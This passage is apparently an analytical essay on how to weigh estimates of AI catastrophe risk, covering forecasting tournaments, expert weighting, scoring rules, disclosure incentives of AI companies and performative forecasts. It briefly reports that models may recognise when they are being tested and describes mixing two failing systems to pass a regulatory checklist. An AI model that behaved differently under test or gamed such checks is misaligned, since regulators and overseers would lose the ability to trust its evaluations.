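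The gap between the tournament's two groups is large enough for a forecasting record to test. If there were 112 independent questions on which the experts said 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%, and none of the events happened, the results would favour the superforecasters by about 20 to 1. But it would be hard to find 112 questions that are enough like extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection separately, and the change in the arithmetic does not affect it. We would not believe a forecaster who predicts an alien landing just because he is good at predicting elections.

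Forecasters often do answer different questions, and a partial remedy is to adjust their scores for how hard each question was. ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters, does this because its superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems now answer new ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* called the adjustment a serious attempt at a real problem, but objected that the comparison is still an extrapolation. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how that comparison comes out.)

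Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who is unsure of the true chance does best by reporting the average of the values he considers possible, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 2% does best by reporting about 1%. That is far above the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because his beliefs imply it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of his range because the score punishes underestimates so heavily, but that is not quite what the score rewards.

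### What the tournament's short-run questions showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Well-educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the tournament's median participant, which put them at about its 3rd percentile.

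Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. On AI, the institute looked at three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

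| Probability given to what happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Faster progress in AI explains all four results, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones. Four independent tests would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but any one of these results favours them by only 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. The results are still a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how quickly AI will improve.

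It is a weaker reason to prefer the experts' estimate of extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) would exist by 2070. According to the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, their median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what such an AI would do, and the benchmarks provide almost no evidence about that. Also, not every "expert" had close knowledge of AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, said he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only some of the participants.

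Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, did better than the typical participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who always expects things to carry on as they are can therefore build an excellent record and keep it until a catastrophe happens.

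Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-run risks, so choosing only the most accurate participants would not have settled whether the risk from AI was high or low. The organisers had hoped that accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to believe. However, with only 38 questions, luck made up a good part of each person's accuracy score, which alone would have hidden a modest relationship. More questions can be scored in 2030.

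### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Engineers face a similar problem when they need the failure rate of a part that has never failed. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and his colleagues developed a solution called the "classical model". The analyst first tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst then weights each expert's answers to the real questions according to that expert's score.

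In one such test, 48 experts estimated how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that American inspectors tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. Each expert gave a median and a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that the average of the medians was 533. The correct number was 200.

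An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the actual shares over n seed questions s₁ to s₄. The calibration score measures how easily chance could explain the difference:

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

C = the probability that a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2nD

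With ten seed questions, an expert whose four intervals contain one, four, four and one of the true values gets a calibration score (C) of about 0.83. An overconfident expert whose intervals contain three, two, two and three gets about 0.002.

Calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores information. For each question,

K = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval i covers. Narrower ranges give a higher K. An expert's weight is proportional to C × (average K), or zero if C falls below a cutoff. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

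Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate. A professional title is therefore poor evidence that someone's ranges are reliable, even in a field where the answers can be checked.

It is harder to show that the weights help. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons scored the weighted average with the model's own formula and on the same seed questions that had determined the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, dealt with the second problem by calculating the weights from 80% of the seed questions and testing them on the other 20%. With ten questions, there are 45 such splits, and they averaged the results over all of them. The weighted average beat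 the equal-weight average in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted average did better in 42.

Performance weighting won because it was more informative. Its calibration on the test questions was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. These tests also use the model's own formula to pick the winner. But Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies that used a simpler measure. On questions not used to set the weights, the true value was closer to the weighted median 74% of the time.

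Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the best experts were just lucky. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and recalculated the scores. The differences between the real experts were far larger than those in the shuffled panels, so some experts are better than their colleagues at questions in their own field.

The model could help with parts of the AI problem. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a cybersecurity application in which one seed question was how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the past year. Similar questions would suit the cybercrime models that Murray and colleagues built, because those models depend on the numbers of attackers and the cost of each attack. Murray and colleagues trained their experts with some simple calibration exercises but did not weight the experts by their results.

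For AI catastrophe, good seed questions are much harder to find. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend questions about future values in the same field as the real question, and treat questions about a neighbouring field's past as a last resort. They also want seed questions to take exactly the same form as the real ones, because skill at one kind of estimate may not transfer to another. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another.

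An analyst could ask AI researchers to forecast next year's benchmark scores, training costs or number of reported incidents. These are good seed questions for forecasts of AI progress, but each calls for a range around a quantity that will have some value, whereas a catastrophe estimate is the probability of a single event that may never happen. Seed questions that match a catastrophe estimate would have to ask for the probabilities of rare events, and the analyst would need dozens or hundreds of them. Most recent studies used fewer than 20 seed questions.

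The answers to AI seed questions also tend to be correlated, since one breakthrough can raise scores on every benchmark at once. An expert who misses all ten questions may therefore have made only one mistake. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters without using the actual outcomes. The organiser divides forecasters into separate groups and rewards each forecaster for predicting another group's median. If the people in that group are careful and well informed, the best way to predict their median should be to work out the true answer. The tournament used a version of this method for its long-run questions.

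In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on ten short-run questions about topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three groups. The first competed for prizes based on the Brier score. The second, the reciprocal group, competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that nobody would score them. The reciprocal group's median forecasts were as accurate as the Brier group's, and both beat the unscored group's. When the researchers scored the full range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (p = 0.03). In a second study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, and largely converged on a ranking.

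In those cases, people could find evidence that pointed towards the truth. Karger and colleagues assume the same in their mathematical model. Each forecaster receives a signal equal to the true answer plus an independent error that averages zero, and more effort makes the error smaller. If every signal is too high by the same amount, all the forecasts will be too high by that amount, and no forecaster will lose a prize because of it.

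Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This works for an obscure article, but not for test results that an AI company keeps secret. An employee who knew that an unreleased model was unusually dangerous would score better by ignoring that knowledge.

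Narayanan and Kapoor add that any future panel will know the 2022 medians, so its members can easily match one another by predicting something close to those. Estimates could then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

### Percentages and odds

A scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, but for very small risks they may have no settled number to report. That would explain why the public's answers to the Forecasting Research Institute changed so much with the format of the question. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, quotes the medians for extinction caused by AI: 2% when the institute asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million in a follow-up that gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked people to complete the phrase "1 in X". The second answer is 600,000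 times smaller than the first. (For extinction from any cause, the follow-up's median was 1 in 15 million.)

At least one of the two formats must have produced wildly wrong answers, but the experiment can't show which. People rarely use percentages below 1%, so asking for a percentage may push answers up, while mentioning lightning may push them down. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

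titotal suggests another reason for high answers, which is that people mistake ignorance for a moderate probability. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might think it arrogant to go below 5% for a supereruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. However, a novel technology has no such record of eruptions behind it, and the same modesty is more reasonable there.

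Better formats are still a research aim, and *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists finding and validating them among the institute's plans after the tournament. One way to validate a format would be to ask about events whose frequency is already known, such as deaths from lightning or rare diseases. Researchers could compare each answer with the true rate without waiting to see whether thousands of rare events happen. That would show which format gives better numbers for familiar risks, though people might still make different mistakes about AI.

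### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters reply that decision-makers will act on somebody's view of AI whether or not that person has a record. A minister who ignores scored forecasts has to rely on speeches, reputations and instinct, none of which come with a count of past mistakes. Someone who has repeatedly been surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when he calls the next warning hype, and so does someone who keeps predicting disasters that don't happen.

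This argument is persuasive within limits. The tournament's participants were far more accurate than the public, and luck alone doesn't explain the differences in performance among Cooke's experts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on AI milestones is evidence about future milestones. They also say that anyone who must choose should prefer forecasting specialists to AI experts on extinction, because past research found the specialists more accurate. The tournament's results don't support that preference, since the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI questions.

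A decider can make better use of records by splitting the estimate into two parts. The chance that AI causes extinction depends on how soon very capable systems arrive and on what happens once they do. Records on benchmarks and other milestones bear on the arrival date. The tournament will add to these records with a 2030 question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom does so, deciders should trust the superforecasters less about when such systems arrive. But the superforecasters' estimate of a 1% chance of extinction if such systems exist by 2070 will be no easier to check than it was in 2022.

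## What a report is worth when the estimator has a stake in the decision

Unlike the forecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had little to gain from anyone acting on their answers, a company that reports the risk of its own AI system has a great deal to gain, because a regulator may use the report to decide whether to permit the system's release. The company is often the only party that has studied the system closely, so the regulator can't just ask someone else. Economists have studied this problem for decades and found that a self-interested report can still be worth reading, but its value depends on how much the estimator's interests differ from the decision-maker's and on whether the estimator loses anything by lying.

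### What a biased adviser can convey

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. "The risk is 2%" is cheap talk when no one will ever score the forecast. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such messages can convey when speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

Suppose a system's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number, but the regulator doesn't. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to equal the danger, so for a danger of 0.6 it would choose a strictness of 0.6. The company wants the strictness to be lower by b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

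Suppose b is 0.1, so the company wants a strictness 0.1 below the danger of its system. If the regulator believes every report, a company with a danger of 0.6 will report 0.5. If the regulator foresees this and adds 0.1 to every report, the company will subtract 0.2, and so on without end. The regulator can therefore rely only on a coarse message. The company says "high" if the danger is above 0.7 and "low" if it is below, and the regulator sets the strictness at the middle of that range, 0.85 or 0.35. At a danger of 0.7, the company wants a strictness of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Above 0.7 it prefers to say "high", and below 0.7 it prefers to say "low".

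In general, at most N different messages can be credible, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) restates this rule as a series of thresholds for b. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model to judge the honesty of AI systems that give advice, gives the regulator's average loss as the sum of the cubes of the ranges' lengths, divided by 12. For b = 0.1, that is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or 0.031. With no report, the average loss is 1/12, or 0.083.

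| Company's bias (b) | Messages that survive | Regulator's loss, as a share of its loss with no information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

These are the best cases. The regulator may also ignore everything the company says, and then the company has no reason to say anything useful.

The company loses from this distrust too. At b = 0.1, its average loss would be 0.01 if it could commit to telling the truth, but it is 0.041 with only two messages. An honest company therefore has a selfish reason to want someone to check its reports.

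In this example, the reassuring message is vaguer, since "low" covers 70% of the possible danger levels and "high" only 30%. For a campaigner who wants stricter rules than the danger warrants, the ranges are reversed, so "high" covers everything above 0.3. In both cases, the regulator learns more from a statement that goes against the speaker's interest.

Many decisions about AI are a choice between approval and refusal. If the company wants approval however dangerous the system is, cheap talk (unverifiable claims with no penalty for lying) conveys nothing, as Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. Most AI companies don't fit this case, because their staff would also die in an extinction. But suppose a company would accept a 20% risk and the regulator would accept only 5%. The company has no reason to hide a risk of 30%, which both would refuse, but it does have a reason to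 blur the difference between 3% and 15%, because it wants approval at either level and the regulator would approve only the lower one.

Comparisons can be more credible than absolute claims. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants only to make a sale. Each product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, as is the minimum quality the buyer will accept, which the seller doesn't know. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller names the better product, the buyer expects 2/3 and buys two-thirds of the time. Naming the worse product wouldn't make a sale more likely, so the seller has no reason to lie. Similarly, a regulator might believe a company about which of its two models is safer without believing that either is safe. This reasoning fails if one model is more profitable, because even a small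 preference for selling it could determine which one the company calls safer.

### Advisers who want opposite things

A regulator who distrusts one adviser can ask another. *A model of expertise* (2001) considers two experts who know the truth and speak one after the other. The decider never gains by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always gains if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, a single statement from each never reveals everything, though a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other can reveal the whole truth.

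The result about experts with the same bias understates the value of a second report in practice, because the model gives both experts identical knowledge. Two AI companies that both want looser rules may have run different tests, in which case the second report is worth having.

Wolitzky also describes a way to get the whole truth at once, by having both experts report at the same time. If their reports match, the decider acts on them, and if they differ, the decider does something extreme that both experts dislike. Neither expert can then gain by lying if the other tells the truth. But this works only if a disagreement proves that somebody lied. The tournament's superforecasters had no obvious reason to lie, and they still disagreed enormously about extinction from AI. Punishing people for disagreements like that would mostly teach them to agree.

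Opposed experts also need to know the same facts. An advocacy group that wants strict rules can challenge a company's reasoning, but it can't contradict a claim about a model it has never used. To benefit from an opposed expert, a government would have to give that expert access to the model.

### When silence gives the answer away

A company that can hide evidence but can't fake it is in a weaker position than one that can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of the first case, called "verifiable disclosure", to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

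Suppose five companies have measured how often their systems evade a safeguard and found rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. A regulator can verify any result it sees, and assumes that a silent company has the average rate of all the silent companies. If everyone is silent, that average is 3%, so the companies with 1% and 2% publish. The average for the others is now 4%, so the company with 3% publishes. That leaves an average of 4.5%, so the company with 4% publishes. The last company can stay silent, but everyone then knows its rate is 5%.

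This reasoning fails if a silent company might not have run the test. Suppose half of all companies haven't, and their average rate is 3%. The companies with rates of 4% and 5% now benefit from staying silent, because the regulator will assign a silent company a rate of about 3.4%. Requiring every company to run the test would expose them, even if no one had to publish the results.

The reader also has to be suspicious enough of what a report leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated decider who knows what evidence could exist, and what the interested party wants, may get all of it from that party alone. If the decider lacks this knowledge, competition between interested parties is not generally enough to bring out all the evidence, though it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Jin, Luca and Martin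 (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory in laboratory experiments and found that receivers were too trusting when senders withheld information, so senders did not always disclose it. A legislator new to AI is probably closer to those receivers than to the sophisticated decider.

A company can show a regulator its test results and incident logs, but its estimate of the probability of catastrophe is only a judgement. Disclosing records that the regulator can verify can therefore improve the evidence behind the estimate, but it doesn't let the regulator verify the estimate itself.

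*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying on test evidence and ignoring the company's word. A company would pay an entry fee and choose a licence that caps its price according to how its system performs in tests. The regulator would design the licences so that only companies meeting the standard could expect to recover the fee. Singh and colleagues prove that the scheme can work perfectly only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails.

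A checklist can easily break that condition. Suppose a system has to score above 70% on each of two tests. A company has one system that scores 100% and 50%, and another that scores 50% and 100%, so both fail. If the company sends each query to one of them at random, the service averages 75% on each test and passes, although neither system has improved.

### Paying for accuracy when approval is worth more

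If the decider scores the estimate and pays for accuracy, an estimator who lies can expect a smaller payment. But a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who don't care what results from their report. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who do care. In its example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and asks a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner for the chance of rain.

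Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast is 50% or higher, and the rental is worth $100 to the forecaster. The mayor pays her a bonus of $200 minus $200 times her Brier penalty. She thinks the chance of rain is 40%. Forecasting 50% instead of 40% lowers her expected bonus by $200 × 0.1², or $2, but gets her the $100.

Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which combines with the expert's own interest in the decision to make a proper score:

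payment = proper score − the expert's benefit from the decision

The mayor deducts $100 from the forecaster's pay whenever he rents the hall. She then neither gains nor loses overall from the rental, and exaggerating costs her $2.

The mayor has to know what the decision is worth to the expert. If he deducts only $90, she still gains $10 from the rental and will exaggerate whenever she thinks the chance of rain is between about 28% and 50%. Raising the bonus to $20,000 would narrow that range to about 48–50%. Boutilier proved more general limits on how far an expert's report will depart from her true estimate, and on how much the decider can lose, when the decider is unsure of the expert's interests.

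For an AI company, the equivalent of the $100 deduction is a fee equal to the whole value of being allowed to release a model. The company knows that value better than any regulator and would have a reason to understate it. A company that paid the fee would also gain nothing from approval, so it might not build the model.

### Demanding a stricter report

A regulator can instead let companies exaggerate, then correct for it. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse an estimator who is penalised for inaccuracy but gains from approval. They write mainly about AI agents that ask permission to act without supervision, but they also mention regulators who base authorisation on self-reported risk assessments. They prove that the best approval rule for the decider always gives some estimators a reason to misreport, but that the decider can predict the exaggeration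 and set the approval threshold high enough to cancel its effect.

Lovén and Tarkoma's reports are probabilities of success, so a 1% risk of catastrophe is a 99% chance of success. Let p_min be the lowest chance of success that the regulator would accept if it knew the truth. The regulator should approve only reports at or above a stricter level, the "reserve" r₀, which solves

D(p_min, r₀) = value of approval ÷ weight on accuracy

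D(p, r) is the expected penalty that a company adds by reporting r when it believes p. For the Brier score, D(p, r) = (r − p)². For the logarithmic score,

D(p, r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Suppose the regulator accepts a risk of up to 1%, so p_min is 0.99. Approval is worth $1 billion to the company, and each point of logarithmic penalty costs it $100 billion, so the ratio is 0.01. The equation then gives an r₀ of about 0.9984. The regulator has to require a reported risk of 0.16% or less to approve every company whose true risk is below 1% and no others.

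| What the company believes its risk is | Expected cost of reporting 0.16% | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Not needed | Reports 0.1% and gets approval |
| 0.5% | $0.23 billion | Reports 0.16% and gets approval |
| 1% | $1 billion | Has no preference |
| 2% | $3.2 billion | Reports 2% and accepts refusal |

If the regulator took reports at face value and approved every one of 1% or less, companies with a risk of up to 2.7% would be approved. Instead of a sharp cutoff, the regulator could also let the chance of approval rise steadily from zero to certainty as the reported risk falls from 0.35% to 0.16%. Any slower rise would lead to some wrong decisions.

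With the Brier score at the same ratio, no reserve exists. A company with a 1% risk that reports zero adds only 0.01², or 0.0001, to its expected penalty, and the prize for approval is 100 times larger. A regulator who approved only reports of zero risk would still let in companies with risks of up to 10%. Lovén and Tarkoma show that a lottery could still separate the safe companies from the dangerous ones. Here the regulator would approve a random 1% of the companies that reported zero risk, which would keep out the dangerous systems but also 99% of the safe ones.

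The logarithmic score always has a reserve, because its penalty for wrongly calling an event impossible is infinite. But the reserve becomes absurdly low as the value of approval rises. If approval were worth $10 billion in the example above, the regulator would have to demand a reported risk of about 1 in 6 million. At $100 billion, the regulator would have to demand about 1 in 10⁴⁶. No risk analysis could support such a number, and the company would report it only to get permission.

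Lovén and Tarkoma list several limits of their analysis. The regulator has to know both the value of approval and the weight on accuracy, and the model covers only one decision with two possible outcomes. They also distinguish between regulators who use a report only to approve or refuse and people who need the number itself. In the example, every company with a risk between 0.16% and 1% reports 0.16%. The regulator still makes the right decision, but an insurer who set a premium from that report might charge a sixth of what it should. Estimates of AI risk reach investors, legislators and the press as well as regulators, so this problem would be hard to avoid.

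### No one can collect after an extinction

The reserve depends entirely on a penalty that the company expects to pay if disaster follows. In the example, a company that reported a 0.16% risk would then owe about $644 billion, compared with about $461 billion if it had reported an honest 1%. If the true risk is 1%, this difference adds $1.84 billion to the expected cost of the lie. The lie also saves the company about $0.84 billion in expected penalties, because a lower reported risk scores better in the more likely case that no disaster happens. This leaves a net expected cost of $1 billion, which balances the prize.

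If the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left to collect the $644 billion. Only the saving remains, so the company does best by reporting zero risk, whatever it believes, even before it counts the value of approval. Taking a deposit in advance would not help, because nobody would be alive to suffer its loss.

The courts and the company might survive a smaller catastrophe, but few companies could pay $644 billion. Raising the penalty beyond what the company owns has no further effect. Scoring can therefore give companies a much stronger incentive to forecast honestly about modest accidents, where they can pay the penalty, than about the disasters that worry people most.

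### Whose interest the warnings serve

In most of the models above, the decider knows which way the estimator is biased. But people disagreed about which way the speakers were biased in the warnings of September 2026. The dispute matters because a warning is evidence of high risk only if the speaker would have been less likely to give it had the risk been low.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If she believes that warnings are good for business, she might expect a company to issue one 90% of the time when the risk is high and 60% of the time when it is low. A warning should then raise her estimate only to 14%. If she believes that warnings hurt the company, she might expect one 60% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it is low, and a warning should raise her estimate to 40%. Two senators who start with the same estimate can therefore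 reasonably reach very different ones after the same warning, because they disagree about the company's incentives.

People who call the warnings marketing argue that a technology capable of ending humanity sounds capable of transforming any business. Strict rules might also burden small rivals more than the leading companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion that month, about twice the figure in its previous funding round. But its revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, which would have raised its valuation even without the warnings, so the increase is weak evidence that the warnings are marketing.

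But the warnings can also harm AI companies. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether AI companies could grow, and that retail investors had "every reason to question that path". Members of Congress responded to Coxon and Hubinger by promising a bill to ban superintelligence, which an advertising campaign would be unlikely to seek.

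Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. In the last week of September, OpenAI held back a new model after it did badly in safety evaluations, and Sam Altman had signalled that the company would not go ahead with its share listing amid mounting safety risks. Each decision could have other explanations, but a company that delays a product gives up revenue. Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, which Altman and Elon Musk echoed, is weaker evidence, because a company gives up nothing by offering to slow down only if its rivals do the same, and the leading company might welcome a slowdown that preserves its lead.

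A speaker's interests can also differ from the company's. Hubinger and Marks lead safety research, and public alarm strengthens the case for giving such teams more money and computing power. Anthropic said in September that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July, Hindustan Times reported. Someone who warns of extinction also gets attention and the respect of people who share the fear, but may lose friends, a job or, in Coxon's case, shares that were about to vest. None of this makes the warning false, just as we still ask fire chiefs about fires even though they have an interest in people fearing them.

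Decision-makers who can't tell what motivates an estimator can give more weight to statements that hurt the speaker whichever theory of the motive is right. For example, a company's admission that it can't reliably tell whether its product is safe is unlikely to attract anyone, whereas a claim that its technology could end the world may attract some investors.

### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

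Anthropic made both kinds of statement in the prospectus for its share listing. Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how the lawyers would word it. Later that month, Reuters and other outlets obtained a draft in which Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and the company kept that phrase in the version it later made public.

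The draft devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risks and 48 to the business. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks. Few if any companies had ever suggested to investors that their product could lead to human extinction, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times.

American securities law lets investors sue a company that leaves an important fact out of its registration documents, so Anthropic had a reason to include the warning in its prospectus even if it put buyers off. The warning could still have been marketing, because Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that the company also presented itself in the document as best placed to deal with the danger.

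But the threat of lawsuits also makes the warning less informative about how large the risk is. Lawyers who fear being sued over an omission will include a 0.01% risk as readily as a 10% risk, since adding a paragraph takes little effort. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The warning is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers considered extinction plausible enough to mention, but it is almost no evidence for Hubinger's "more than 10%" over any much smaller figure.

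The law penalises a company for hiding things that could lower its share price while investors are alive, such as a smaller disaster, a public panic or a ban. It doesn't penalise hiding the risk of extinction as such, because no shareholder would survive to sue. A company might mention extinction mainly because the subject could lead to such a disaster, panic or ban.

The more useful passages are about the company's ability to judge its own systems. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when someone is testing them, and that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that these may go unnoticed until after release. These admissions do not make the product more attractive, and they bear on how far a regulator should trust the company's estimates of risk.

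A legal duty to disclose bad news also changes what people can infer from silence. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) modelled companies that investors can sue for hiding bad news, and found that the threat of lawsuits makes companies less likely to volunteer good news. If investors expect the law to force bad news out, a company that says nothing already looks fairly healthy, so it has less need to announce good news. Where there is no such duty, silence should reassure people much less.

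The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not say how much Anthropic spends on it. A reader might infer that the amount is unimpressive, just as the regulator in the example inferred the worst about the last silent company. But companies seldom publish such figures, and Anthropic had volunteered the 6% a few weeks earlier. That share was for one sample week, though, and outsiders don't know how typical the week was.

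## Estimates that change the decision they inform

Even an honest, well-informed estimator can publish a figure that turns out wrong because people act on it. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how regulators, legislators and companies respond to the risk, so any single overall figure includes a guess about what they will do.

Two forecasters might agree that the risk is 8% if a regulator does nothing and 1% if it imposes strict rules. One thinks there is a 10% chance of strict rules, so her overall estimate is 7.3%. The other thinks the chance is 90%, so his is 1.7%. Their overall estimates differ only because they disagree about what the regulator will do, although they seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is.

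Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made guesses of this kind in their forecasts, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before a larger one could happen. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. The published medians don't show how much these expectations lowered the catastrophe forecasts. A forecast may be low partly because the forecasters expected protective laws, so a legislator who takes it as a reason not to pass any could be misled.

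### When publication changes the risk

The difficulty gets worse if the regulator decides by reading the forecast, because every figure the estimator could publish can then turn out wrong. Say the risk is again 8% without strict rules and 1% with them, and the regulator imposes the rules whenever the published figure is 5% or more. Publishing 8%, or anything else from 5% upwards, makes the true risk 1%, while publishing 1%, or anything else below 5%, leaves it at 8%.

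If a regulator responds gradually, a published estimate can still be correct after the regulator acts on it. Suppose the regulator does nothing at a published risk of 1%, takes full measures at 8%, and scales its measures evenly in between. For a published figure f between 1% and 8%, the true risk is then 9% − f, so a published figure of 4.5% is correct.

| Published figure | True risk if the regulator acts only at 5% or more | True risk if it responds gradually |
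|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 8% |
| 3% | 8% | 6% |
| 4.5% | 8% | 4.5% |
| 6% | 1% | 3% |
| 8% | 1% | 1% |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, replied that a public forecast can come true if the response to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

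The proof uses a graph with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting risk on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 100%. The two are equal along the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. For the regulator with a 5% threshold, the line breaks and jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

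Some later writers doubted that people respond so smoothly. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel (1995) among those who concluded that the result rarely applies. This doubt is serious for AI regulation because a regulator usually either grants permission or refuses it.

A consistent figure may still be a bad one to publish. If the published figure is 4.5%, the regulator takes half measures and the risk stays at 4.5%, although full measures would have cut it to 1%. There can also be several consistent figures. For example, a frightening forecast might convince governments that AI is a decisive weapon and start a race to build it, so that the risk would be 9% after any forecast of 5% or more and 2% after any lower one. Forecasts of 2% and 9% would then both be accurate, and accuracy alone gives no reason to choose the safer one.

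### What accuracy rewards

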